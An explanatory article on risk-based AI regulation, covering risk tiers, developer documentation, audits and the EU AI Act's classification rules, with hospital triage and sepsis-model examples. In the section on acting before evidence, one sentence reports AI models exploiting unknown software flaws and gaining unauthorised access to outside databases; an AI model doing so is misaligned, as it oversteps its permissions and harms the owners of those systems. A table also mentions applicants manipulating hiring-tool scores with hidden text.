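# Risk-based AI regulation, model documentation and AI oversight bodies

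## What the three steps are and how they fit together

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) ties the legal duties on a product to the harm it could do. Such laws and proposals tend to use the same three steps. Lawmakers sort AI into risk tiers, each with its own duties. They require the companies that build AI to document what it is for, how they tested it, and where it fails. And they give a public body or an outside auditor the job of checking. The European Union's AI Act follows this design across many uses of AI, from hiring to policing, and recent laws in California and New York apply parts of it to the most capable models.

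### Models, systems and the parties responsible

An AI model is the trained program itself, such as a large language model. An AI system is a product or service built on one or more models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives two OpenAI examples. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. These additions affect safety, because a filter may block dangerous requests, and software that lets the model operate other programs may create new dangers.

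A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks, unlike a model that does a single job, such as reading X-rays. Other companies can build general-purpose models into their own products. The most capable ones are called frontier models.

The developer is whoever builds a model or system and puts it on the market. EU law calls this party the "provider" and, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also applies the term to a company that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system in their own work, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applicants. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. A product often has two developers, one that trained the model and another that built the system on top of it.

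Risk, in the same EU definitions, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A fault in software that controls a power grid might justify strict rules even if it occurs only once in decades, while a spam filter's daily mistakes do little harm. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German network regulator, accordingly lists spam filters and computer games among the great majority of applications, which face few duties or none. Both probability and severity are hard to measure for AI. Engineers in older safety-critical industries can often show that a system meets a numerical reliability target, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet do this for general-purpose AI. Lawmakers therefore tend to set tiers by things that are easier to observe, such as a system's purpose or the amount of computation used to train a model.

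### Why AI is hard to regulate from outside

The main difficulty is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do, which economists call information asymmetry. A developer knows what data it trained the model on, which safety problems it found, and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders usually learn only what the developer chooses to publish. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers, but Bengio and colleagues note that secrecy can also conceal bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. Universities and regulators cannot check by repeating the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies also have more capable models internally than the ones they sell.

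Published test results only partly close this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, points out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much to trust a high score.

Even a regulator with complete access to a company's files would still be uncertain about its models, because the developers do not fully understand them either. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use.

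AI products also change after release, so a regulator can't assume, as it could with a kettle, that later units will be the same as the one it approved. A developer may retrain the model, connect it to new data or alter the software around it without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can be accurate when the auditor reaches it and misleading within days or weeks. Major laws take years to draft and bring into force, while the best systems become more capable from month to month.

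General-purpose models are also widely used. A small number now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and a model's developer cannot foresee, let alone test, everything that others will build on it. A flaw in one model can spread to every product that depends on it. Fixing the model also improves many products at once, which gives regulators some leverage. But a sound model can still go into a badly designed product, so checks on the model cannot replace checks on its uses.

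### How each step depends on the others

Each of the three steps addresses part of this problem. The risk tier determines which duties a system's maker has, so the maker of a tool that screens job applicants has specific duties that the maker of a spam filter does not. The documents give outsiders evidence they would otherwise lack, and the overseer or auditor checks whether that evidence is true.

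Each step depends on the one before it. Without documents, an auditor has to reconstruct the product's history from interviews and guesswork. If no risk tier applies to the product, no one is required to write those documents, and a company that volunteers them can decide what to leave out.

Tiers also depend on information from developers, which proposals often overlook. To decide whether a developer belongs in a tier at all, a regulator needs facts such as how much computation the developer used in training or what its models can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on AI that companies use only internally, argues that regulators cannot compel a developer to disclose these facts until they have established that the law covers it, and cannot establish that without the facts. A duty to register with the regulator eases the problem but still depends on companies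 coming forward. A tier is therefore only as reliable as the first few facts a company provides, so someone has to be able to check those too.

### An example: a hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The vendor built it on a general-purpose model from another company, so the vendor and the model company are developers and the hospital is a deployer. Arrangements like this are now common, though triage is not yet a typical use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals to estimate that 77% used generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) in 2025, most often to write consultation notes. Of those hospitals, 85% had some tools from outside developers other than the supplier of their patient-record software.

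The performance of a triage tool depends heavily on the choice of model. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model versions from 2025 on 39,375 past cases from a Greek university hospital and compared their answers with the urgency levels physicians had assigned at the time. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The best performer, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached 0.467. Results also varied with the settings of a single product, as GPT-5 scored 0.258 in its slower "thinking" mode and 0.176 in its "instant" mode. The study is a limited guide to a real purchase because the physicians it used as the standard also make mistakes, and because it used one fixed instruction with no adaptation to the task, which a serious vendor would improve on. Newer models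 may well do better. Of the study's findings, the spread between models is the most likely to apply to a real purchase.

Without the tier, nobody has a specific duty to test the tool for triage. The model company can say that it sells a general-purpose product and never offered it for medicine, the vendor can say that it did not train the model, and the hospital may assume that one of them has done the testing.

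If the risk tier exists but the model documentation does not, the hospital cannot find out which model the tool runs on, which patients the vendor tried it on, or in which direction it errs. When Nedos and colleagues asked the models which patients needed admission, GPT-5 in thinking mode erred towards sending home people whom the physicians had admitted, while DeepSeek's model erred heavily towards needless admissions. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, and staff would need to take quite different precautions against each error.

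If a system has a risk tier and documentation but nobody checks the vendor's figures, the hospital has to take them on trust. Those figures can be higher than what outside studies find. One example is an older and simpler kind of hospital AI, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is sold by Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of patient-record software. Epic's documentation for the first version reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the probability that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering more than 920,000 patients and found a score of 0.65. Scores at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

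Epic's figures may have been accurate for the three sites they came from, but prediction models often do worse on patients unlike those they learned from. This is a stronger reason to check a model's documentation than the possibility of misstatement, because even accurate figures may not hold at the hospital relying on them. The second version of the model did better in a test on 227,091 hospital stays, with scores from 0.82 to 0.92. However, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports wide variation between institutions and many false alarms, and advises each hospital to run its own validation.

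### Who does the checking

Engineers and trade officials have long dealt with this problem in other products. They use the term conformity assessment for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes four kinds of assessor: the supplier, the purchaser or user, an independent body, and the government.

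Self-assessment by the developer is the cheapest arrangement, and it gives the work to the people who know the product best, but they also want to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow a review or sign off early to meet a launch date. For ordinary goods, self-assessment is often good enough. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* that regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration when a failure would do little damage, penalties for selling faulty goods are adequate, or the authorities can easily take such goods off the market. Sorting AI products by risk helps to identify those that fit this description.

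Assessment by the customer lets a hospital test the tool on its own patients, which no other method fully allows. But the hospital sees only the product's outputs, and many customers do not check them thoroughly. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that among US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 70.7% had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models and 56.9% had checked them for bias. Only 58.1% monitored the models after installation. These figures were rising, but they are the hospitals' own reports, so they may be too high. It is also wasteful for thousands of buyers to repeat the same examination.

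In a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the sale compares a developer's claims or conduct with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Testing a model on exam questions only produces a measurement. An audit also needs a standard or specific claim to compare that measurement with, and an auditor who gathers evidence systematically and is accountable for the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers see confidential material, including training records and staff interviews, and publish their conclusions without disclosing it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by a US civil-liberties group, says outside assessment has fewer conflicts of interest and draws on a wider range of expertise than internal review. It adds that evaluations that reliably measure what the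 assessor wants to know remain very hard to construct, a problem that independence does not solve.

Inspection, in the technical sense, means examining a product, design or process against requirements, partly by professional judgement. Private firms can do this too, but government inspectors have more authority. Depending on the law, they can demand records that a company would rather not share and order a product off the market, whereas a private auditor normally depends on a contract or on a law that obliges the company to cooperate. The usual weakness of government inspection is a lack of expertise, since public bodies often struggle to recruit people who understand the newest models.

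These methods work together. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratory tests and backs them with market surveillance, recalls and penalties. Governments can also have someone vet the private assessors, which is called accreditation.

### Rules before release and liability after harm

Tiers, documents and checks mostly operate before anyone is hurt. A developer that must test its triage tool before sale breaks the law by skipping the test, even if no patient is harmed. Some duties continue after release, such as monitoring a product in use and reporting serious incidents, but these also apply even if no one has been injured.

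Liability applies once someone has been injured. A patient whom the tool wrongly ranked as non-urgent can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful, even with uses that legislators didn't foresee. Such claims are hard to win when AI is involved, because the patient has to connect the harm to somebody's mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices when responsibility is spread over the model developer, the builder of the application, the deployer and the user. Much of the evidence is also in the developer's files. It is unclear whether existing liability law is adequate for these cases.

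The two approaches meet in court, where documents written before release become evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to let companies show reasonable care in advance rather than argue about it after something goes wrong. This is attractive to a careful company and its insurers, but less obviously good for the patient, who may face a defendant holding a certificate from an auditor that looked at the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the people their products affect.

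## The case for matching rules to risk, and the objections

Governments matched rules to risk long before they regulated AI. Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes, which determine what the maker must do. The maker of a tongue depressor has few duties beyond registration and proper labelling, while the maker of a pacemaker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it.

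"Risk-based regulation" can also refer to how regulators spend their own time. In 2004 the UK's finance minister asked the businessman Philip Hampton to find ways to ease the burden of inspections without weakening protection. *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005) counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities making more than 3 million inspections a year, and found that many were in the wrong places. In one year, trading standards officers, who check such things as shop scales, reached only 60% of high-risk premises, yet made twice as many visits to low-risk premises as to high-risk ones. One pet cemetery, licensed as a waste site, received eight inspections a year. Hampton recommended that every regulator base its work on a risk assessment. The Environment Agency had already begun scoring waste sites by risk, and its inspections of them fell from 125,000 a year to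 84,000.

Food, environmental and financial regulators in many countries adopted similar methods, often by copying one another. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes the usual steps. A regulator decides which harms it exists to prevent and how much risk it will tolerate. It estimates how much harm each firm could do and how likely that harm is, taking into account how well the firm is managed. It then gives the firm a score and assigns inspectors accordingly. British food inspectors relied mainly on judgement to assess firms, while environmental regulators used formulas. The Financial Services Authority, which then supervised British banks, had fifteen risk categories.

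AI laws mostly follow the medical-device version. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) traces the EU's AI Act to European product-safety law. But agencies enforcing such laws also need Hampton's version, because they cannot examine every product in even the highest tier.

### Why not treat every product alike?

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, oversees about 8 million workplaces but can inspect fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Because OSHA chose some of its inspections at random, Johnson, Levine and Toffel were able to measure their effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine-learning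 predictions to decide which workplaces to inspect. This is good evidence that targeting works where a regulator has long injury records to learn from, but AI regulators don't yet have comparable records.

A second argument is proportionality, the principle that the burden of a rule should match the harm it prevents. The same paperwork is a greater burden for small firms. Hampton cites a survey in which firms with two employees spent over six hours per employee each month on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in firms with more than 50. If every AI product had to meet the full set of duties, small developers of harmless products would be among the first to give up. Tiers leave them room to experiment, and let lawmakers be stricter with dangerous products without imposing the same duties on everyone else.

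### A worked example

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems. In this invented example, 100 of them each cause €1 million of expected harm a year, and the other 900 each cause €1,000. An assessment costs €50,000 and halves the harm a system does. The benefit of risk tiers comes from assessing only the first 100, where each assessment prevents €500,000 of expected harm a year, and not the other 900, where each would prevent €500.

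| Policy | Cost of assessments | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess all 1,000 systems | €50 million | €50.45 million | €0.45 million |
| Assess only the 100 harmful ones | €5 million | €50 million | €45 million |
| Assess 80 of the harmful ones and miss 20 | €4 million | €40 million | €36 million |

Assessing every system saves barely more than it costs, because €45 million is spent on systems that do almost no damage. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on sorting systems correctly by risk. AEI, a US think tank, similarly says that risk management in general should produce few false alarms and few misses, and should cost less than the harm it addresses.

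Missing a harmful system costs about nine times as much as assessing a harmless one, because the first error forgoes €450,000 of net benefit and the second wastes €49,500. On these numbers, a regulator should assess any system with more than about a one in ten chance of being harmful, so doubtful cases belong in the higher tier.

In practice, classification errors are likely to put products in too low a tier. Companies that classify their own products save money by choosing the lower tier, and officials can be too generous as well. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators reviewed old assessments and found that their supervisors had overrated the quality of firms' internal controls by about 30%.

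The example also assumes that an assessment does equal good in every harmful system. Black and Baldwin question this with two imaginary companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement removes only 20 units. Millco presents 80 units, and the same money removes 60. A regulator that always targets the highest risk would choose Scatterco and remove a third as much risk. The difference may matter less in practice, since Johnson and colleagues found that sending inspectors to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well as sending them where visits would help most. But rare events provide too little data to predict either the harm or the benefit of a visit, and the worst AI harms may be rare.

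### Can rights be weighed against benefits?

Some critics reject the arithmetic altogether. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the digital-rights group Access Now argued in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that fundamental rights are non-negotiable and that nobody may balance them against company interests. In the worked example, a system that wrongly rejected a handful of asylum seekers could escape assessment because its total harm was small. Access Now also argued that no safeguard could make some uses acceptable, such as identifying people remotely by their faces or guessing their gender from their appearance. It called for bans on such uses and a human rights impact assessment of every other AI application, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to build or use it.

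Risk tiers can meet part of this objection, because the top tier can be a ban, as it is for some uses under the AI Act. Many rights can also be weighed against other aims, and European courts allow governments to limit rights such as privacy and free expression when the limit is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The better objection is to letting companies do the weighing, since a company that stands to profit from a product is a poor judge of what the product may do to other people's rights.

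Assessing every application thoroughly would be expensive. Screening them all briefly, then fully assessing the doubtful ones, would cost far less and catch many of the wrongly classified systems that worry Access Now. The two sides may be closer on this than their slogans make them seem, since Access Now accepts a role for risk assessment once the rights assessment is complete.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over their data whatever the level of risk. Leufer, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argues that the AI Act protects human rights less well because it departs from this model. The GDPR still applies to AI systems that process personal data, which reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, doubt that rights were ever the main motive for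 the EU's rules. They attribute the rules to Europe's particular politics and history, and conclude that other countries that care about rights need not copy them.

### Harms that are hard to count

Kaminski's main objection is that risk regulation works best on things regulators can measure. They can count car crashes and wrong doses of medicine, but a loss of dignity or autonomy has no obvious unit, and regulators tend to leave harms they can't count out of the analysis. She cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks, saying it could not quantify the risk. Fairness raises a different problem because lawyers disagree about what it means. Some think it means treating everyone identically, while others think it requires making up for existing disadvantage, so a developer has to choose a definition before measuring it.

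One of Kaminski's cases shows how a convenient measure can mislead. US health systems used an algorithm to identify patients who needed extra care, with the cost of treating each patient as the measure of need. Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. In 2019 researchers found that the resulting bias had reduced the number of Black patients identified by more than half. The case supports her objection, but it also shows the value of measurement, because the researchers exposed the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with the patients' health.

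Governments regulate many risks that they cannot calculate. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, though it concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of them. A legislature can assign tiers without measuring every harm. It can put hiring software in a high tier simply because it thinks unfair rejection is serious. Measurement becomes a problem when a developer has to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The draft AI Act required tests against "probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone could set one for an injury to dignity. Her objection is therefore stronger against the tests within a tier than against the use of tiers.

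Many small harms can add up to more than a few large ones. In the worked example, the 900 minor systems together do less damage than one harmful system. If there were 900,000 of them, they would cause €900 million of harm a year, nine times as much as the 100 harmful systems. Spending €50,000 to assess each one would still not make sense, because each assessment would prevent only €500 of harm. A duty that halved the harm for less than €500 per system would be worthwhile, and so would a single correction to a model that many of the systems share.

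Adding up harms product by product can also miss risks that come from connections between products. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, regulators thought it enough to check that each bank was stable. Baldwin and Black (2016) write in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that these regulators did not recognise the danger from links between banks. AI regulators could miss a similar danger. If many employers use the same screening model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned down by all of them, although the error looks minor to each employer.

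### Categories that age and choices that scores conceal

Risk categories designed for today's AI products may not fit later ones. The Commission drafted the AI Act before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) finds that the training, outputs and supply chains of generative AI do not match the assumptions behind existing rules. It recommends regulating uses and their effects, and relying sparingly on technical proxies. This is sensible for uses such as hiring, which a rule can still cover when the software changes. It does not help much with general-purpose models, which have no single use, so legislators have turned to proxies such as training compute.

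Regulators can also test whether their categories still work. Hampton wanted every inspection programme to include a few random visits, partly to check the risk assessment. For AI, this would mean examining some products from the lowest tier. Black and Baldwin warn of "model myopia", in which officials look only for the dangers already on their list. Random visits therefore help only if inspectors are free to look for other dangers. During the financial crisis, Canada's banking regulator set up a committee to identify emerging risks, and an AI regulator could do the same at little cost.

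Kaminski also sees a problem with the sharp boundaries between the EU's categories, which she calls "cliff effects". Companies can face very different duties for similar products on either side of a boundary, which gives them a reason to describe a product so that it falls just below one. Adding more tiers would make the differences in duties smaller, but it would also create more boundaries to argue about.

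Where to draw a line is a political question, even when officials present it as a technical one. Black and Baldwin stress that every scoring system contains decisions about which harms count, how to measure them and how much failure to tolerate. Kaminski gives an example from food safety. To convert the results of animal studies into a safe level for people, US regulators settled on a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was largely a judgement about caution. She has the same worry about the AI Act, which leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies and so lets them settle contested policy questions. The public dispute over the Act was also political. Some participants wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now answered that classification was meant to protect people, not to keep the list short.

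The usual reply is that regulators without a scoring system also make choices, because they can't enforce every rule everywhere. A written system at least makes those choices visible, and Hampton wanted the methods open to scrutiny. But when something goes wrong at a firm with a low score, officials then have to explain why they were not watching it. They may also lack the political support to act on a high score, even if it is published. After the financial crisis, the head of the Financial Services Authority and the governor of the Bank of England both told a parliamentary committee how much hostility they would have met if they had tried to restrain the banks during the boom.

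### Liability, sector regulators or no AI law

The main alternatives to risk tiers are liability after harm, regulation by existing sector agencies, and no AI-specific law at all. Liability compensates people and gives them a hearing, which risk regulation usually does not. Kaminski adds that court cases show regulators which harms their rules have missed, so a system of advance rules with no lawsuits can become static.

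However, lawsuits work poorly for small losses, because few people will go to court over a few euros. They are also poorly suited to harms that take years to appear, and the damages from a disaster could exceed everything the responsible company owns. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause, and that competition pushes them to advance anyway. Hampton's report gives an example of the same incentive, though it involves a fine rather than damages. A man received £60,000 for dumping toxic waste, and the court fined him £30,000.

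Liability and advance rules therefore work better together, provided that neither cancels the other. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device barred patients from bringing certain claims under state law. An AI law should state whether complying with it also bars claims. If it does, the new regulation takes a legal remedy away from patients and job applicants.

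The second alternative relies on agencies that already exist. In a 2023 white paper, the UK government asked its regulators to apply five common principles to AI within their own fields, without a new statute. One advantage is expertise, since a financial regulator already understands lending and a medical regulator knows what a safe device looks like. Another is that this approach avoids writing one set of rules for products that have little in common. It can also include risk tiers, which medical regulators have used for decades.

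Relying on sector agencies leaves gaps between them. Hampton found a small local authority in charge of safety at one of the largest industrial sites in southern England because the law classed the site as a warehouse. If it had been a factory, the national safety regulator would have been responsible. General-purpose models are even harder to assign to an agency, because the company that trains one may be outside every regulated sector but have customers in all of them. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues for regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications. Sector agencies seem well suited to uses such as lending and medicine, but someone else, in a new or existing agency, has to examine the underlying models.

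A country without AI-specific laws still has laws that apply to AI. Kaminski notes that US disability law already makes an employer answerable for a hiring tool that unfairly screens out disabled applicants, and that the tool's developer may have to answer to the consumer protection agency. People who want no AI-specific laws worry about premature rules and the cost of complying with many different ones. The second worry has a basis in the United States, where, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, state legislatures considered over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and some 38 states adopted about 100 measures. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that year, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

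Relying on general law makes most sense where AI causes familiar harms and the victims know about them. It works less well when nobody outside the company can see the problem, because general law seldom requires a developer to test a model or keep records of the results. Texas and Utah offer a partial compromise, the "regulatory sandbox", which lets a company try out a product under lighter rules for a limited time while the state learns which rules it needs.

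### Acting before the evidence is in

Part of the case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. Scholars call the general problem the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, regulators know too little to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is so widely used that it is difficult to change. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dilemma for AI, in which acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They point out that some dangers are no longer hypothetical, since AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

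They answer that the first rules should produce evidence for later ones, and they take California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as the model. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the means to check. The state had sketched this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It is a reasonable way out of the dilemma because a duty to disclose commits lawmakers to much less than a technical standard does. If a reporting rule turns out to require the wrong information, lawmakers can rewrite it without forcing anyone to redesign a product.

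*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a related argument against requiring too much evidence before acting. If governments act only on well-documented risks, they will neglect those that nobody has studied, and companies will have little reason to study them. The paper criticises a proposal to base policy on research milestones, such as a classification of AI risks. It objects that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been reached, and that existing work arguably meets some already.

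Rules that generate evidence also have weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from the regulated companies, which can choose what to study and how to present it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the comments that US agencies receive on AI policy, warns of "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A regulator that collects thousands of pages but has nobody to analyse them may be little better informed than before.

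Disclosure also does not protect anyone directly, so some authority must have the power to act when a company reports a serious danger. Singer and colleagues accept that further policy should follow SB 53. They also expect California's first decisions, such as which companies to cover and how much detail to require, to shape its policy for years. A reporting law can therefore entrench mistakes too, especially if it exempts the companies whose evidence lawmakers would most need to discover those mistakes.

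## Sorting AI systems by their use

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties start later. It sorts AI systems mainly by their "intended purpose", the use the developer describes in its instructions and sales material. Two companies that sell very similar software can therefore have quite different duties if one offers it to employers and the other to job applicants. The general-purpose models underneath such products have separate rules.

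Developers sort their own systems before putting them on the market. They first check whether the Act bans the use. If it does not, they check whether the system is part of a regulated product or has one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, either of which can make it high-risk. Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk tier. Developers must also check whether people have to be told that they are dealing with AI, a duty that can apply in any tier.

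### Banned uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans "social scoring", which penalises people for unrelated behaviour or personal traits. It prohibits using AI to predict from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, or to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion, and police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. These eight bans have applied since February 2025.

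The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists a ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added this ban to the Act, effective 2 December 2026. The Act usually relies on a system's intended purpose, but under this ban the developer of an ordinary image generator can break the law without meaning to offer such images. This happens if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and the developer lacks adequate safeguards.

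The ban on using such a system is narrower, because it applies only to deployers who intend to make this material. Private users are not deployers, so they are left to criminal law.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route covers AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two conditions. The system must be a product listed in Annex I of the Act or a safety component of one, and the product's own safety law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Much of the AI in regulated products meets neither condition, and the Commission stresses in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) that only a subset of these products is high-risk.

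The second route is for sensitive uses, which Annex III lists under eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, including public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
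- courts and elections

Most AI in these areas is not high-risk, because the annex names particular uses within each. The list is exhaustive, although the European Commission can change it under certain conditions. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the wording closely. Software that judges creditworthiness is high-risk if it assesses people, but not if it assesses only companies. An accounting firm's tool for detecting money laundering also falls outside the law enforcement category, because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations and not acting for the police. A person wrongly flagged by that tool might suffer almost as much as one wrongly flagged by police software. The list is therefore only a rough guide to harm, but developers can usually tell from its wording whether their systems are high-risk.

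Some systems qualify by both routes. The hospital triage tool described earlier is probably one, since emergency triage is on the Annex III list and diagnostic software is often a medical device. The developer of such a system follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

### The exemption, and the exception for profiling

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have an Annex III use but little influence on decisions. A system qualifies if it does any one of these things:

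- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepares material for an assessment

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, exempt software may file visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it loses the exemption if it labels some documents "useful" and others "less useful". Exempt software may also give a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but not recommend a decision in a particular case. A developer that meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that the remaining risk is low, but the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and applied only to systems that do not materially affect the outcome.

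Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take an AI system out of the high-risk class. The Commission reasons that high-risk systems must already have human oversight, so having it cannot also exempt them. Developers also cannot avoid the class by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. If several modules or AI agents together influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system.

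An AI system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. The draft guidelines give the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. It could qualify for the exemption because it detects patterns, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and becomes high-risk.

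A developer that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before sale, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Registration gives outsiders a chance to notice a doubtful claim. But a developer that decides its product has no Annex III use does not have to register it, so the worst classification errors may be missing from the database.

The Commission was due to publish guidance on this by 2 February 2026 but did not release a draft until 19 May. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

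### Disclosure duties and everything else

Article 50 requires developers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Developers of generative AI must mark its output in a way that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data.

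The developer of a hiring chatbot that scores applicants has duties under both the high-risk tier and this "limited risk" tier, although the Commission presents the Act as a pyramid with the second below the first. Developers who stop at the first tier that fits can therefore miss some of their duties.

The Act sets no specific duties for the remaining systems, such as spam filters. Their developers and deployers must still take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendments clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Other laws, including data protection and consumer law, continue to apply.

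### What high-risk developers and deployers must do

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the developer. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* guide summarises the technical ones, which include risk management, data quality, documentation and logging. The table below lists the main duties of the developer and the deployer for a tool that screens job applicants.

| Who | Main duty | What it means for a hiring tool |
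|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manage risks throughout the product's life | Test whether the tool ranks women or disabled applicants lower, and correct it |
| Developer | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Check past hiring data for old discrimination |
| Developer | Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Let authorities reconstruct how the tool produced a ranking |
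| Developer | Give clear instructions and make human oversight possible | State the tool's limits and let recruiters overrule a score |
| Developer | Achieve suitable accuracy and security | Stop applicants manipulating scores with hidden text |
| Developer | Run a quality system, complete a conformity assessment and register | Confirm before sale that the tool meets the requirements |
| Developer | Monitor the product and report serious incidents | Investigate complaints and fix faults after sale |
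| Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | Train recruiters and give them authority to reject a ranking |
| Deployer | Monitor use and keep logs for at least six months | Stop using the tool if it appears to discriminate |
| Deployer | Inform the people affected | Tell applicants, staff and their representatives about the tool |
| Deployer (some only) | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Required of a city council but not of most private employers |

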